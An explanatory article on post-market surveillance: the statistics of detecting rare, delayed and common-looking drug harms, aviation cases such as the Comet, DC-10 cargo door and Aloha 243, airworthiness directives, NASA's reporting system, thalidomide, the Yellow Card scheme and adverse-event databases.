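# Post-market surveillance of drugs, aircraft, medical devices and AI: catching failures that appear after release

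## Why tests before release miss rare and delayed failures

Post-market surveillance means watching a product after its release to find and correct failures that earlier tests missed. Regulators and manufacturers have built systems to do this for medicines, aircraft and medical devices, and lawmakers have begun to require something similar for artificial intelligence. For medicines, the practice is called pharmacovigilance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), follows the World Health Organization in defining it as detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the harm that drugs do.

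Tests before release cover a limited number of people or flying hours over a limited time. After release, exposure (how much people use the product) can grow a thousandfold within a year or two, revealing failures that the tests missed. Some are so rare that a trial has too few participants to include a case. Others are delayed and appear only after the trial has ended. Still others occur often enough and early enough for a trial to include them, but remain hidden because they look exactly like something that happens to people anyway, such as a heart attack.

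### Rare failures and the rule of three

If investigators give a new drug to n people and none suffers a certain harm, the drug may be incapable of causing it, or the investigators may have been lucky. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how high the risk of that harm could plausibly be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, drawing on a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

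If each person runs a risk p, then one person escapes the harm with probability 1 − p, and all n escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that one person's outcome does not affect another's. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

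p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n people in a trial has a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This approximation is good even for small groups. With 20 people it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

If a drug trial of 3,000 people finds no cases, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the result is also compatible with a drug that would harm 1,000 of the first million people to take it.

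Rearranging the same equation gives the number of people needed to find a harm of known frequency: n ≈ 3/p. *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) gives 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. A 1-in-10,000 reaction would take 30,000. One case is weak evidence, because a single illness may have many causes. A 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of the rarer reaction would take about 63,000 people.

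Few medicines come close to these numbers. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had received each one before approval. The table compares their medians with the two worked examples. The last two columns are calculated using the equations above.

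| People studied | Highest rate compatible with no cases | Chance of at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (median, medicines for rare diseases) | 1 in 111 | 3% |
| 1,787 (median, other medicines) | 1 in 596 | 16% |
| 3,000 (worked example) | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 9,772 (median, vaccines) | 1 in 3,257 | 62% |
| 30,000 (worked example) | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The numbers have also fallen, from a median of about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 onwards. Bouwman and colleagues attribute this to faster routes to approval and to the growing share of medicines for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients.

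Regulators know about this gap and have accepted it. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its American and Japanese counterparts, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people in total to be exposed to the drug, and states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

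Even the bound of 3/n can make a drug look safer than it is. It applies only to people like those in the trial, and according to the FDA, trials often leave out children, the elderly, pregnant women, and patients with kidney or liver disease. The bound also assumes that investigators report the events they see, but according to Onakpoya, they do not always report events that affect fewer than 2% of participants, or in some cases fewer than 5%, even when they have collected the data. For a very rare illness, the bound may also be too loose to be useful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The bound is then 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year,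 the trials have ruled out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

### Delayed failures

A larger trial costs more and can detect rarer harms, but it cannot detect a harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. Suppose a drug causes a disease no sooner than three years after treatment, and the trial runs for one year. However dangerous the drug is, each participant's chance of developing the disease from it during the trial is zero. The probability of seeing no such cases is (1 − 0)ⁿ, which equals 1 for any number of participants n. Because this result was certain in advance, it gives no information about whether the drug causes the disease. The rule of three therefore applies only to harms that appear within the year.

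To catch slow harms, the EMA guideline calls for 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. It is based on the observation that most adverse drug events first occur within the first few months. The guideline includes a calculation for the smallest group, although Bouwman and colleagues write that it offers none for its thresholds. If none of the 100 patients has a serious event, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. A 3% risk of serious harm is high for a drug that treats a mild chronic complaint, and the guideline requires no data beyond twelve months unless there is a specific reason for concern.

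Picato, a gel for patches of sun-damaged skin known as actinic keratosis, shows how tests before release can miss a delayed harm. Bouwman and colleagues found that 1,165 people had received it during development, none for longer than three days. The EU authorised it in November 2012. In a later three-year study, 15 of 240 Picato patients (6.3%) developed skin cancer in the treated area, against 2% of those on another treatment, imiquimod, according to EMA's *Risks of Picato for actinic keratosis outweigh benefits*. The harm was common enough that, had the cancers appeared at once, there would have been about 70 among the 1,165 people treated during development. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the miss to the short exposure, but for a delayed harm the length of follow-up matters more than the length of treatment.

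### Failures hidden among common events

Picato's harm was also hard to see because the condition it treated, actinic keratosis, can turn into skin cancer by itself. Doctors therefore had no particular reason to suspect the gel when any one patient developed cancer.

A drug's harm is hard to detect when it adds cases of a disease that patients also get without the drug. Suppose a disease strikes 1% of patients a year without a drug and 1.5% with it. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, investigators should expect 22 or 23 cases in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone typically moves such a difference by about six cases either way, so the gap is weak evidence of harm. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the investigators would need roughly 7,700 people in each group. They would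 need this many even though the drug harms one user in 200 every year, fifty times the frequency of the 1-in-10,000 reaction above.

The increase in heart attacks caused by some COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, built up over a longer period, and the Merck Manuals' *Drug Efficacy and Safety* notes that it was not apparent in shorter, smaller trials. The EMA guideline provides for larger trials when a drug might add to an already high rate of illness or death, but someone has to suspect the particular harm beforehand.

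Some harms, at the other extreme, are so unusual that a handful of cases is enough to raise the alarm, like the limb defects in children whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Detection can depend as much on how conspicuous a harm is as on how often it occurs.

### Detecting, assessing and correcting

Surveillance after release has three steps. The first is to detect a signal, which is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but short of proof. The second is to assess whether the product is the cause, how often the harm occurs, and whether the benefits still justify the risk. The third is to correct the failure, which may mean a new warning, a repair, a restriction on use or a complete withdrawal.

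Part of the safety signal for Picato came from studies of a different substance. The UK medicines regulator's alert *Ingenol mebutate gel (Picato)* described four studies of a chemical relative of the drug, which together showed more skin cancer after 14 months in patients who used it than in those who used a gel without the active ingredient. Other studies of Picato itself had shown no increase. After its safety committee assessed this conflicting evidence, EMA concluded that Picato "may increase the risk of skin cancer". The drug's effect also wore off, and patients had alternatives. The European Commission had already suspended Picato on 17 January 2020, while the review was still under way, and it withdrew the authorisation on 11 February at the manufacturer's request, more than seven years after approval.

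The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022) describes how engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sort fault reports and make a quick, qualitative judgement of each potential hazard. If the danger is urgent, the FAA acts immediately and completes the analysis later. Otherwise, the engineers first calculate the risk to the whole fleet.

Detection can be passive or active. In passive surveillance, also called spontaneous reporting, authorities wait for doctors, users or manufacturers to report adverse events, meaning any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. This is cheap and covers every user from the first day. It works best for conspicuous harms, such as certain severe skin reactions and blood disorders. The FDA advises companies to follow up quickly on reports of these because drugs so often cause them. But reports are often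 incomplete, and their number varies with media attention, regulators' announcements and the time since launch. They also do not show how many people used the product without harm, so nobody can calculate the true rate of harm from them.

In active surveillance, investigators search the records of everyone exposed or contact users directly, instead of waiting for reports. They might ask each patient who collects a prescription to fill in a questionnaire, or follow all recipients of a drug through insurance and hospital records and compare them with similar patients who did not receive it. Because they know how many people were exposed, they can calculate and compare rates, which can reveal that a drug is causing more cases of an already common event. However, patients and doctors may not answer, and billing records may lack the diagnosis or laboratory result needed to determine whether the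 drug caused harm.

Bouwman and colleagues studied 498 medicines and found that only one, Picato, was withdrawn for safety reasons. Manufacturers gave commercial reasons for withdrawing 41 others. The researchers conclude that the safety plans attached to new medicines have been adequate. That conclusion is generous, because weak detection would also produce few withdrawals. The FDA warns that a problem can exist even when no signal has been found.

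### Harms before correction

How much damage a failure does before anyone stops it depends on four quantities:

harms before correction ≈ failure rate × exposure per unit of time × (detection delay + correction delay)

The detection delay runs from when the failure first occurs to when someone recognizes it. The correction delay runs from then until a fix, restriction or withdrawal reaches the products in use.

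If 50,000 new patients start a drug every month and it seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, it harms 5 people a month. If it takes 18 months to recognize the problem and another 6 to correct it, the drug harms 5 × 24 = 120 people. A trial of 3,000 patients would have had 0.3 cases on average.

These quantities depend on one another. Suppose that the regulator needs ten reports to recognise the problem and receives a report of one case in nine. Recognition then requires 90 cases, which is why it takes 18 months. If the drug sells ten times as fast, those 90 cases accumulate in under two months, and the number of people harmed before recognition stays the same. But 300 people, instead of 30, are harmed during the six months of correction. When a product spreads quickly and correction is slow, most of the harm therefore occurs during correction.

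Delayed harms make the total worse than the formula suggests. If the drug's effect takes two years to appear, 1.2 million people will have started treatment before the first case, and 120 of them will fall ill whatever the regulator does afterwards. The formula also treats the failure rate as constant, which is often wrong for machines. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* has separate methods for faults that occur at a steady rate and for parts that wear out. For steady faults, it multiplies frequency by exposure, as the formula here does, then by the probability that the fault leads to an accident and by the expected number of deaths per accident. Engineers calculate this risk separately for the period while airlines are making the repair.

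A more basic assumption is that each failure does limited harm and leaves people able to correct it. A drug may kill a patient and a crash may kill everyone aboard, but doctors, investigators and regulators remain to learn from the failure and protect later users. If a single failure could do unlimited damage, or disable the people who were supposed to correct it, counting the failures that occur before correction would be pointless. Whether AI could fail in that way is disputed.

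The three older regimes all make this assumption. Drug regulators gather reports of suspected reactions, can require further studies after approval (Phase IV), and may change a drug's label, restrict its use or take it off the market. Aviation authorities study accidents, defects and near misses, and can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground a type of aircraft or part. Medical device regulators depend largely on manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The usual remedy is a recall, which can mean either correcting a device where it is or removing it.

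## Aircraft from the Comet to the first ageing fleets, 1954 to 1988

### The Comet

On 2 May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Each flight stretched the metal skin on the way up and relaxed it on the way down. After many such cycles, metal can crack under a load far too small to break it in one go, and the crack grows with each further cycle. Engineers call this delayed form of failure "fatigue".

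De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company and the regulators believed that a cabin which survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. When engineers began to doubt this, the company pressurised a test section of the cabin about 16,000 more times in the summer of 1953. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after some 18,000 cycles, including those from earlier tests. The result looked reassuring because the Comet's planned life was 10,000 flights and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

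On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up as it climbed and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which operated it, stopped Comet passenger services the next day. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness standards, listed possible causes, including fire, gusts, vibration of the control surfaces and fatigue in the wing. The committee thought fire the most likely. De Havilland's engineers did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because a test section had lasted 18,000 pressure cycles.

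BOAC modified its Comets to guard against each possible cause on the list. The chairman of the Air Registration Board wrote to the minister that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but saw no justification for special restrictions. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, while the navy was still raising wreckage from the seabed. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped its Comet services at once, and the minister withdrew every Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

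The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then submerged a whole Comet cabin in a water tank and pumped more water in and out of it to simulate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a burst would be mild enough to leave the origin of the crack intact for examination, whereas a burst with air would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated ones. Wreckage recovered off Elba later showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the roof.

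The earlier test was misleading because de Havilland had first doubled the pressure in the test section. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had never been treated this way. Chance differences between cabins are a less likely explanation. The court's experts expected the lives of such structures to vary by at least nine to one, but even if the test section had been nine times as durable as the weakest Comet, that aircraft should have lasted about 2,000 flights. From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

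An earlier crash may have been a warning. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of it, and the British court saw no sufficient reason to disagree. The FAA nevertheless counts the crash as the first of three structural failures. If fatigue contributed, investigators missed it because the storm was a familiar explanation.

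When BOAC grounded its Comets in January 1954, it stopped exposing passengers to the danger before anyone understood the failure. But the authorities then let the aircraft fly again based on a list of guesses, still without knowing the cause. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 renewed the dispute over how much evidence should be needed to ground a fleet and how much to return it to service.

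### How an airworthiness directive is made

Airlines can often inspect for a fault or repair it while the fleet keeps flying, so most faults do not require grounding every aircraft of a type. The system of continuing airworthiness exists to provide airlines with instructions and deadlines for this work.

The process begins when a mechanic or pilot finds a defect, such as a cracked part or a motor that keeps failing. The airline reports it to the manufacturer and, for certain kinds of defect, to the regulator. If the manufacturer sees a pattern, it may send every operator a service bulletin, which describes an inspection or modification and how to carry it out. Even an urgent bulletin is normally only advice by itself, so an airline can postpone or decline the work.

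The regulator can make the work compulsory. Under the US federal regulations in the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must first find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The 1964 wording, reproduced in *Airworthiness Directives*, a US government page on plain writing, had the same two requirements. The second requirement separates a design or production fault from damage peculiar to one aircraft, and it lets the regulator act before the other aircraft have failed.

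According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a review board first decides whether the condition is unsafe and needs a directive. The agency then usually publishes a proposed rule for comment before issuing the final one. When waiting would be dangerous, it can skip this stage and send an emergency directive straight to operators. The directive identifies the aircraft affected, the work required and the deadline, which may be a date or a number of flights or flying hours. It often adopts the manufacturer's bulletin as its technical instructions. Nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires. Some directives order repeated inspections until a permanent repair, known as terminating action, makes them unnecessary.

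Aircraft are often built in one country and registered in another. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore divides the duties of reporting and correcting defects between the two. The state of registry, where an aircraft is registered, makes sure that airlines' defect reports reach the organisation responsible for the design. The state of design, which is responsible for approving the aircraft type, sends out the corrections it considers mandatory. The state of registry then either adopts them or makes its own assessment and acts on that. An American directive on an American aircraft thus reaches a foreign airline through that airline's own authorities. For imported aircraft, the FAA usually issues directives after the foreign authority has found a problem.

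### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-bodied American jet, entered service in August 1971. Its cargo doors opened outwards, so the pressure inside pushed them against their latches. An electric motor closed the latches. A ground worker then pulled down a handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and shut a small vent in the door. If the latches had not closed fully, the handle was supposed to stick and the vent to stay open, preventing the aircraft from building up pressure.

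According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered the manufacturer to correct the problem. Three airlines then reported that the latch motors were failing. On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wires to give the motors more power. The bulletin, as quoted in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973), described the consequence as closing doors by hand and delaying flights. McDonnell Douglas had received the reports but mistook a safety problem for an inconvenience.

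American Airlines had not done the work, and was not required to, when one of its DC-10s left Detroit on 12 June. A ground worker had struggled to close the rear cargo door and forced the handle down with a knee. At 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door tore off. Air pressure in the passenger cabin then pushed the floor down into the depressurised hold, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor beams. The crew landed by using different amounts of thrust on the remaining engines, and eleven of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries. In later tests, a force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough to shut the vent without engaging the pins. The same bending had probably switched off the cockpit warning light.

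The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents but cannot order repairs. On 6 July it recommended that the FAA require a lock that made it physically impossible to stow the handle unless the pins were engaged, and vents between the cabin and the hold to protect the floor. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the modifications in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He added that full venting might not be feasible.

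The FAA had written a directive, but McDonnell Douglas persuaded it to rely instead on service bulletins and a company campaign to modify the fleet. Shaffer later argued that a bulletin was as effective as a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, written after the second accident, cites congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin.

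On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 burst open about ten minutes after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, as it had over Windsor, but under a heavier load of passengers and seats, and the crew lost control. The crash killed 346 people. Investigators found that the door lacked a support plate, which one of the 1972 bulletins had prescribed to stop people from forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas was supposed to have fitted the plate before delivery, and three of its inspectors had signed records showing the work as done.

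The FAA sent operators an emergency directive within four days. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) describes it as the FAA's first mandatory action on the door. The table is based on the later amended version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), which combined immediate precautions with slower repairs.

| Deadline | Work required |
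|---|---|
| Before further flight | Fit inspection ports and placards, replace the latch wiring, adjust the switches and fit the support plate |
| Before each flight | Have a trained person check the door and tell the crew that it is locked |
| Within 30 days | Change the wiring of the warning system |
| By 1 July 1974 | Install the redesigned latching mechanism and rework the warning system |
| Within 6,000 flying hours of April 1975 | Add a new warning system based on proximity switches |

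Once an airline had installed the last item on all its DC-10s, it could stop the special checks before each flight.

The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the Paris crash, because the records wrongly showed that the aircraft had been modified. Its 1974 directive had the same weakness, since it exempted work "already accomplished", but it also required someone to check the locking pins through the inspection port before every flight. Nobody had done this in Paris. The check could still miss a problem, because the NTSB found the pins hard to see, even with a flashlight, on several modified aircraft it examined.

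The better safeguard was the redesigned mechanism, which kept the vent open unless the pins were in place. McDonnell Douglas had described it in a bulletin dated 25 October 1973, more than four months before the crash, and the FAA made it compulsory on 22 March 1974. The strongest argument for a binding order is therefore that it could have forced airlines to adopt this design sooner, not that it would have corrected one false record. Almost all the deaths occurred during a delay of nearly 21 months in correcting a danger that engineers had understood since Windsor.

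The correction was also narrow. In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger floors on all the wide-bodied jets then in service, but it did not review the cargo doors of other aircraft types until 1989. That February, a Boeing 747 lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out and killed. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a similar door opened on another 747 in 1987.

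### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Defect reports work best for faults that mechanics can see in a part. Misunderstandings between pilots and controllers leave no faulty part to inspect, and the people who know about them may fear losing their licences if they report them. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly avoided a ridge. United told its own pilots about the incident, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

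In May 1975 the FAA set up a national programme for reporting near misses and hazards. But the FAA also punished pilots, so in April 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots. NASA runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA pays for most of it. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report a problem before anyone has been hurt.

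NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the system protects people who file reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

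Reporters also gain limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it can still record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days. The FAA can therefore still punish recklessness, but people who make honest mistakes have a reason to report them.

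By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern problems that are cheap to fix. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that crews could mistake for part of a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed a holding pattern in different directions. Researchers have also used the reports for 64 studies, on subjects such as fatigue, wake turbulence and misheard clearances. The ASRS cannot order corrections, so it depends on airports, airlines and the FAA to make them.

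Like other passive systems, the ASRS cannot show how often events happen. The offer of immunity also biases the reports, because people have more reason to report an event if they broke a rule. The number of reports also rises and falls with the amount of flying. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, and was back up to 106,087 by 2023. NASA (2017) describes the ASRS as a way of detecting sometimes weak signals and generating hypotheses. Estimating how many events go unreported requires a second source of data.

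### Aloha 243 and ageing aircraft

After the Comet, manufacturers changed how they designed against fatigue. The Comet had a "safe life", the number of flights its parts were supposed to last without failing. Boeing and others preferred "fail-safe" structures, in which neighbouring parts would carry the load if one broke. This gave airlines time to find the damage, provided they looked in the right place before the neighbouring parts cracked too. In 1977 a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft operated by Dan-Air lost half its tailplane to fatigue while approaching Lusaka and crashed, killing six people. The remaining structure had not held long enough for anyone to find the crack. Regulators moved towards "damage tolerance", which requires engineers to calculate how fast a crack will grow and schedule inspections before it becomes dangerous.

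On 28 April 1988 Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, was cruising at 24,000 feet between the Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed with the other 94 people aboard. The aircraft was 19 years old and had flown 35,496 hours, well below the 51,000 Boeing had designed it for. But its flights averaged only 24 minutes, and it had made 89,680 of them, more than the 75,000 it was designed for. The number of flights is a better measure of wear on a pressurised cabin than hours flown, because each flight stretches the skin.

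The weak point was where sheets of the aircraft's skin overlapped. On early 737s, Boeing had joined them with glue as well as rivets. The glue could fail when moisture got in, leaving the rivets to carry loads meant for the whole joint. Small cracks then started at many rivet holes in the same row. Each could be too short to seem dangerous, but they could join up and cause a structure designed to stop a single tear to fail. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage.

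Boeing had known about problems with the glued joints since the early 1970s and had issued several bulletins. In 1987 an FAA directive made inspections compulsory, but only for one pair of joints near the top of the cabin, although Boeing's latest bulletin covered others too. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. The NTSB concluded that the failure began in a joint the directive did not cover. It mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage, but also faulted the FAA for its supervision of the airline and for the directive's narrow scope. It noted that neither Boeing nor the FAA had provided a complete permanent repair.

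Unlike the DC-10, the 737 was subject to a binding order, but the order failed because it covered too little and relied on inspectors to find small cracks among thousands of rivets, often at night. After the accident, manufacturers, airlines and regulators reviewed the old service bulletins for each ageing type. They picked out parts that had relied on repeated inspections and that airlines would instead have to replace or modify after a set number of flights. The FAA also required closer inspection of critical structures and programmes to control corrosion. In 1991 Congress told it to check older aircraft and their maintenance records, starting after their fourteenth year in service. Since 2011 US rules have required manufacturers of large airliners to set a limit, in flights or flying hours, up to which tests and analysis show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. An airline may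 fly an aircraft beyond that limit only if new evidence justifies extending it.

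## Thalidomide and the first drug-reporting systems, 1961 to 2001

Harm from a medicine is harder to recognise than an airliner crash, because the injured patients are scattered among different doctors, each of whom may put the injury down to illness or bad luck. Britain had no official system for collecting such cases in the 1950s, and built one because of thalidomide.

### How doctors recognised the harm

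The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1956 as a sedative, and the drug also relieved morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that sellers advertised it as completely safe, and that nobody knows how many women took it because sellers also gave doctors free packets for pregnant patients. Thalidomide reached Britain in April 1958 and was eventually on sale in 46 countries.

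In 1959 German doctors reported the first babies with phocomelia, a defect in which the hands or feet grow from severely shortened limbs. They did not at first connect the defect with thalidomide. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, made the connection in 1961 after repeatedly hearing of such babies, several of them children of colleagues and acquaintances. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, one mother told of tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while she was taking thalidomide, which led Lenz to ask other mothers what they had taken. Of 46 mothers, 41 had used a thalidomide product in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press.

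Lenz presented these findings at a conference on 18 November 1961. Thalidomide was withdrawn from the German market on 27 November and the British market on 2 December. Two weeks later *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had prescribed the drug freely after a company representative recommended it. McBride wrote that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken it had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies had an abnormality of any kind. He ended by asking whether other readers had seen similar cases. There was no official register for such reports, so doctors who suspected a drug was causing harm had to rely on journals to publish their letters.

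It had taken about two years from the first reported cases, and five from the launch, to recognise the harm. The company then took nine days to withdraw the drug in West Germany, although the James Lind Library adds that it had resisted doctors' warnings until newspapers published them. Most other countries withdrew the drug over the next nine months. By then thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 children, over 500 of them in Britain, and Vargesson thinks many others probably died before birth. Affected babies continued to be born after the withdrawal because the drug does its damage early in pregnancy, between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. A woman who took it in the last week of November 1961 would have given birth the following summer.

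Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the birth defects it caused were so unusual. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new pattern of defects in 0.17% of Hamburg newborns, or about 1 in 590, while other malformations had not increased. If the drug had instead caused the same number of extra cases of a familiar defect, the overall rate would have risen only from 1.5%, taking McBride's figure as normal, to about 1.7%. A doctor who delivered a few hundred babies a year could not have noticed that increase.

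Differences between countries provided further evidence. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany none. Canada had more than 150, while the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug, had almost none. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, had resisted pressure to approve it, partly because patients elsewhere had developed nerve damage and partly because she was concerned about its effects in pregnancy. Reports of nerve damage had appeared soon after the drug's launch, and similar complaints later led Lenz to suspect it. In the United States, the early reports of this less severe harm helped prevent birth defects.

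Doctors now use thalidomide again, to treat leprosy complications and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, usually under strict controls to make sure that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their tablets, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

### The Yellow Card

Before thalidomide, a British manufacturer could sell a drug without convincing any independent body that it was safe. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop. On 4 May 1964 Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the country, asking them to report promptly any untoward condition "which might be the result of drug treatment". The committee supplied yellow reply-paid cards for the reports, which gave the Yellow Card scheme its name.

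The official *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (TSO, 2004) found that Dunlop's rules had not changed in forty years. Reporting was voluntary and required only a suspicion, and Dunlop urged doctors not to wait for proof. The committee kept every report confidential, and ministers promised never to use one to discipline a doctor or to question the cost of a prescription. American pilots received a similar assurance in 1976, when NASA began collecting their reports.

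Doctors sent in up to 100 cards a week during the first year, and the total reached nearly 500,000 by 2004. According to Cave's *'The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated'*, the scheme now handles about 60,000 reports in an average year, including some on medical devices. Reports rose sharply after the scheme put yellow cards into family doctors' prescription pads in 1986. Making reporting mandatory seems to have had less effect. According to the review, countries that did so had not raised their reporting rates.

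The review listed 14 major safety problems that the scheme had identified since 1995. Five of them show the range.

| Year | Medicine | Suspected harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Quinolone antibiotics | Inflamed and ruptured tendons | Stronger warnings |
| 1996 | Alendronate, for osteoporosis | Severe damage to the gullet | Warnings and new dosing instructions |
| 1998 | Sertindole, for schizophrenia | Sudden cardiac death | Withdrawn, then reinstated in 2002 with more warnings |
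| 2000 | Cisapride, for stomach disorders | Serious heart reactions | Suspended |
| 2001 | Bupropion, to help people stop smoking | Seizures | Warnings and new dosing instructions |

Only four of the 14 problems led to a ban, suspension or withdrawal. In the other ten, the regulator kept the medicine on sale but changed the warnings, the dose, the permitted uses or the tests that patients needed. Six of the 14 medicines still carried the black triangle. This symbol, introduced in 1976, marks new medicines for which the regulator wants reports of every suspected reaction, not just serious ones, so doctors were watching these six more closely than older drugs. The list includes only problems that the scheme detected, so it cannot be used to estimate how many it missed.

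### National and global databases

A reaction that affects one user in 100,000 may produce only two or three reports in a small country, too few for anyone to see a pattern. The World Health Organization therefore began pooling national reports. Britain joined a pilot study in 1967, and the WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* dates the permanent programme to 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden now maintains the programme's database, VigiBase, which takes reports from more than 160 countries.

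The United States keeps its own database of drug reports. In 2012 the FDA moved these reports into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the name most researchers still use. On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to combine seven databases covering drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across the seven databases.

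The table combines figures from *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) with one figure from EMA's *2025 annual report EudraVigilance*.

| Database | Coverage | Reports | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Worldwide | 42.4 million | 39.5 million |
| EudraVigilance | European Union's database | 31.2 million | not given |
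| FAERS | US, mainly medicines | 26.3 million | 20.3 million |
| VAERS | US, vaccines | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| JADER | Japan | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |

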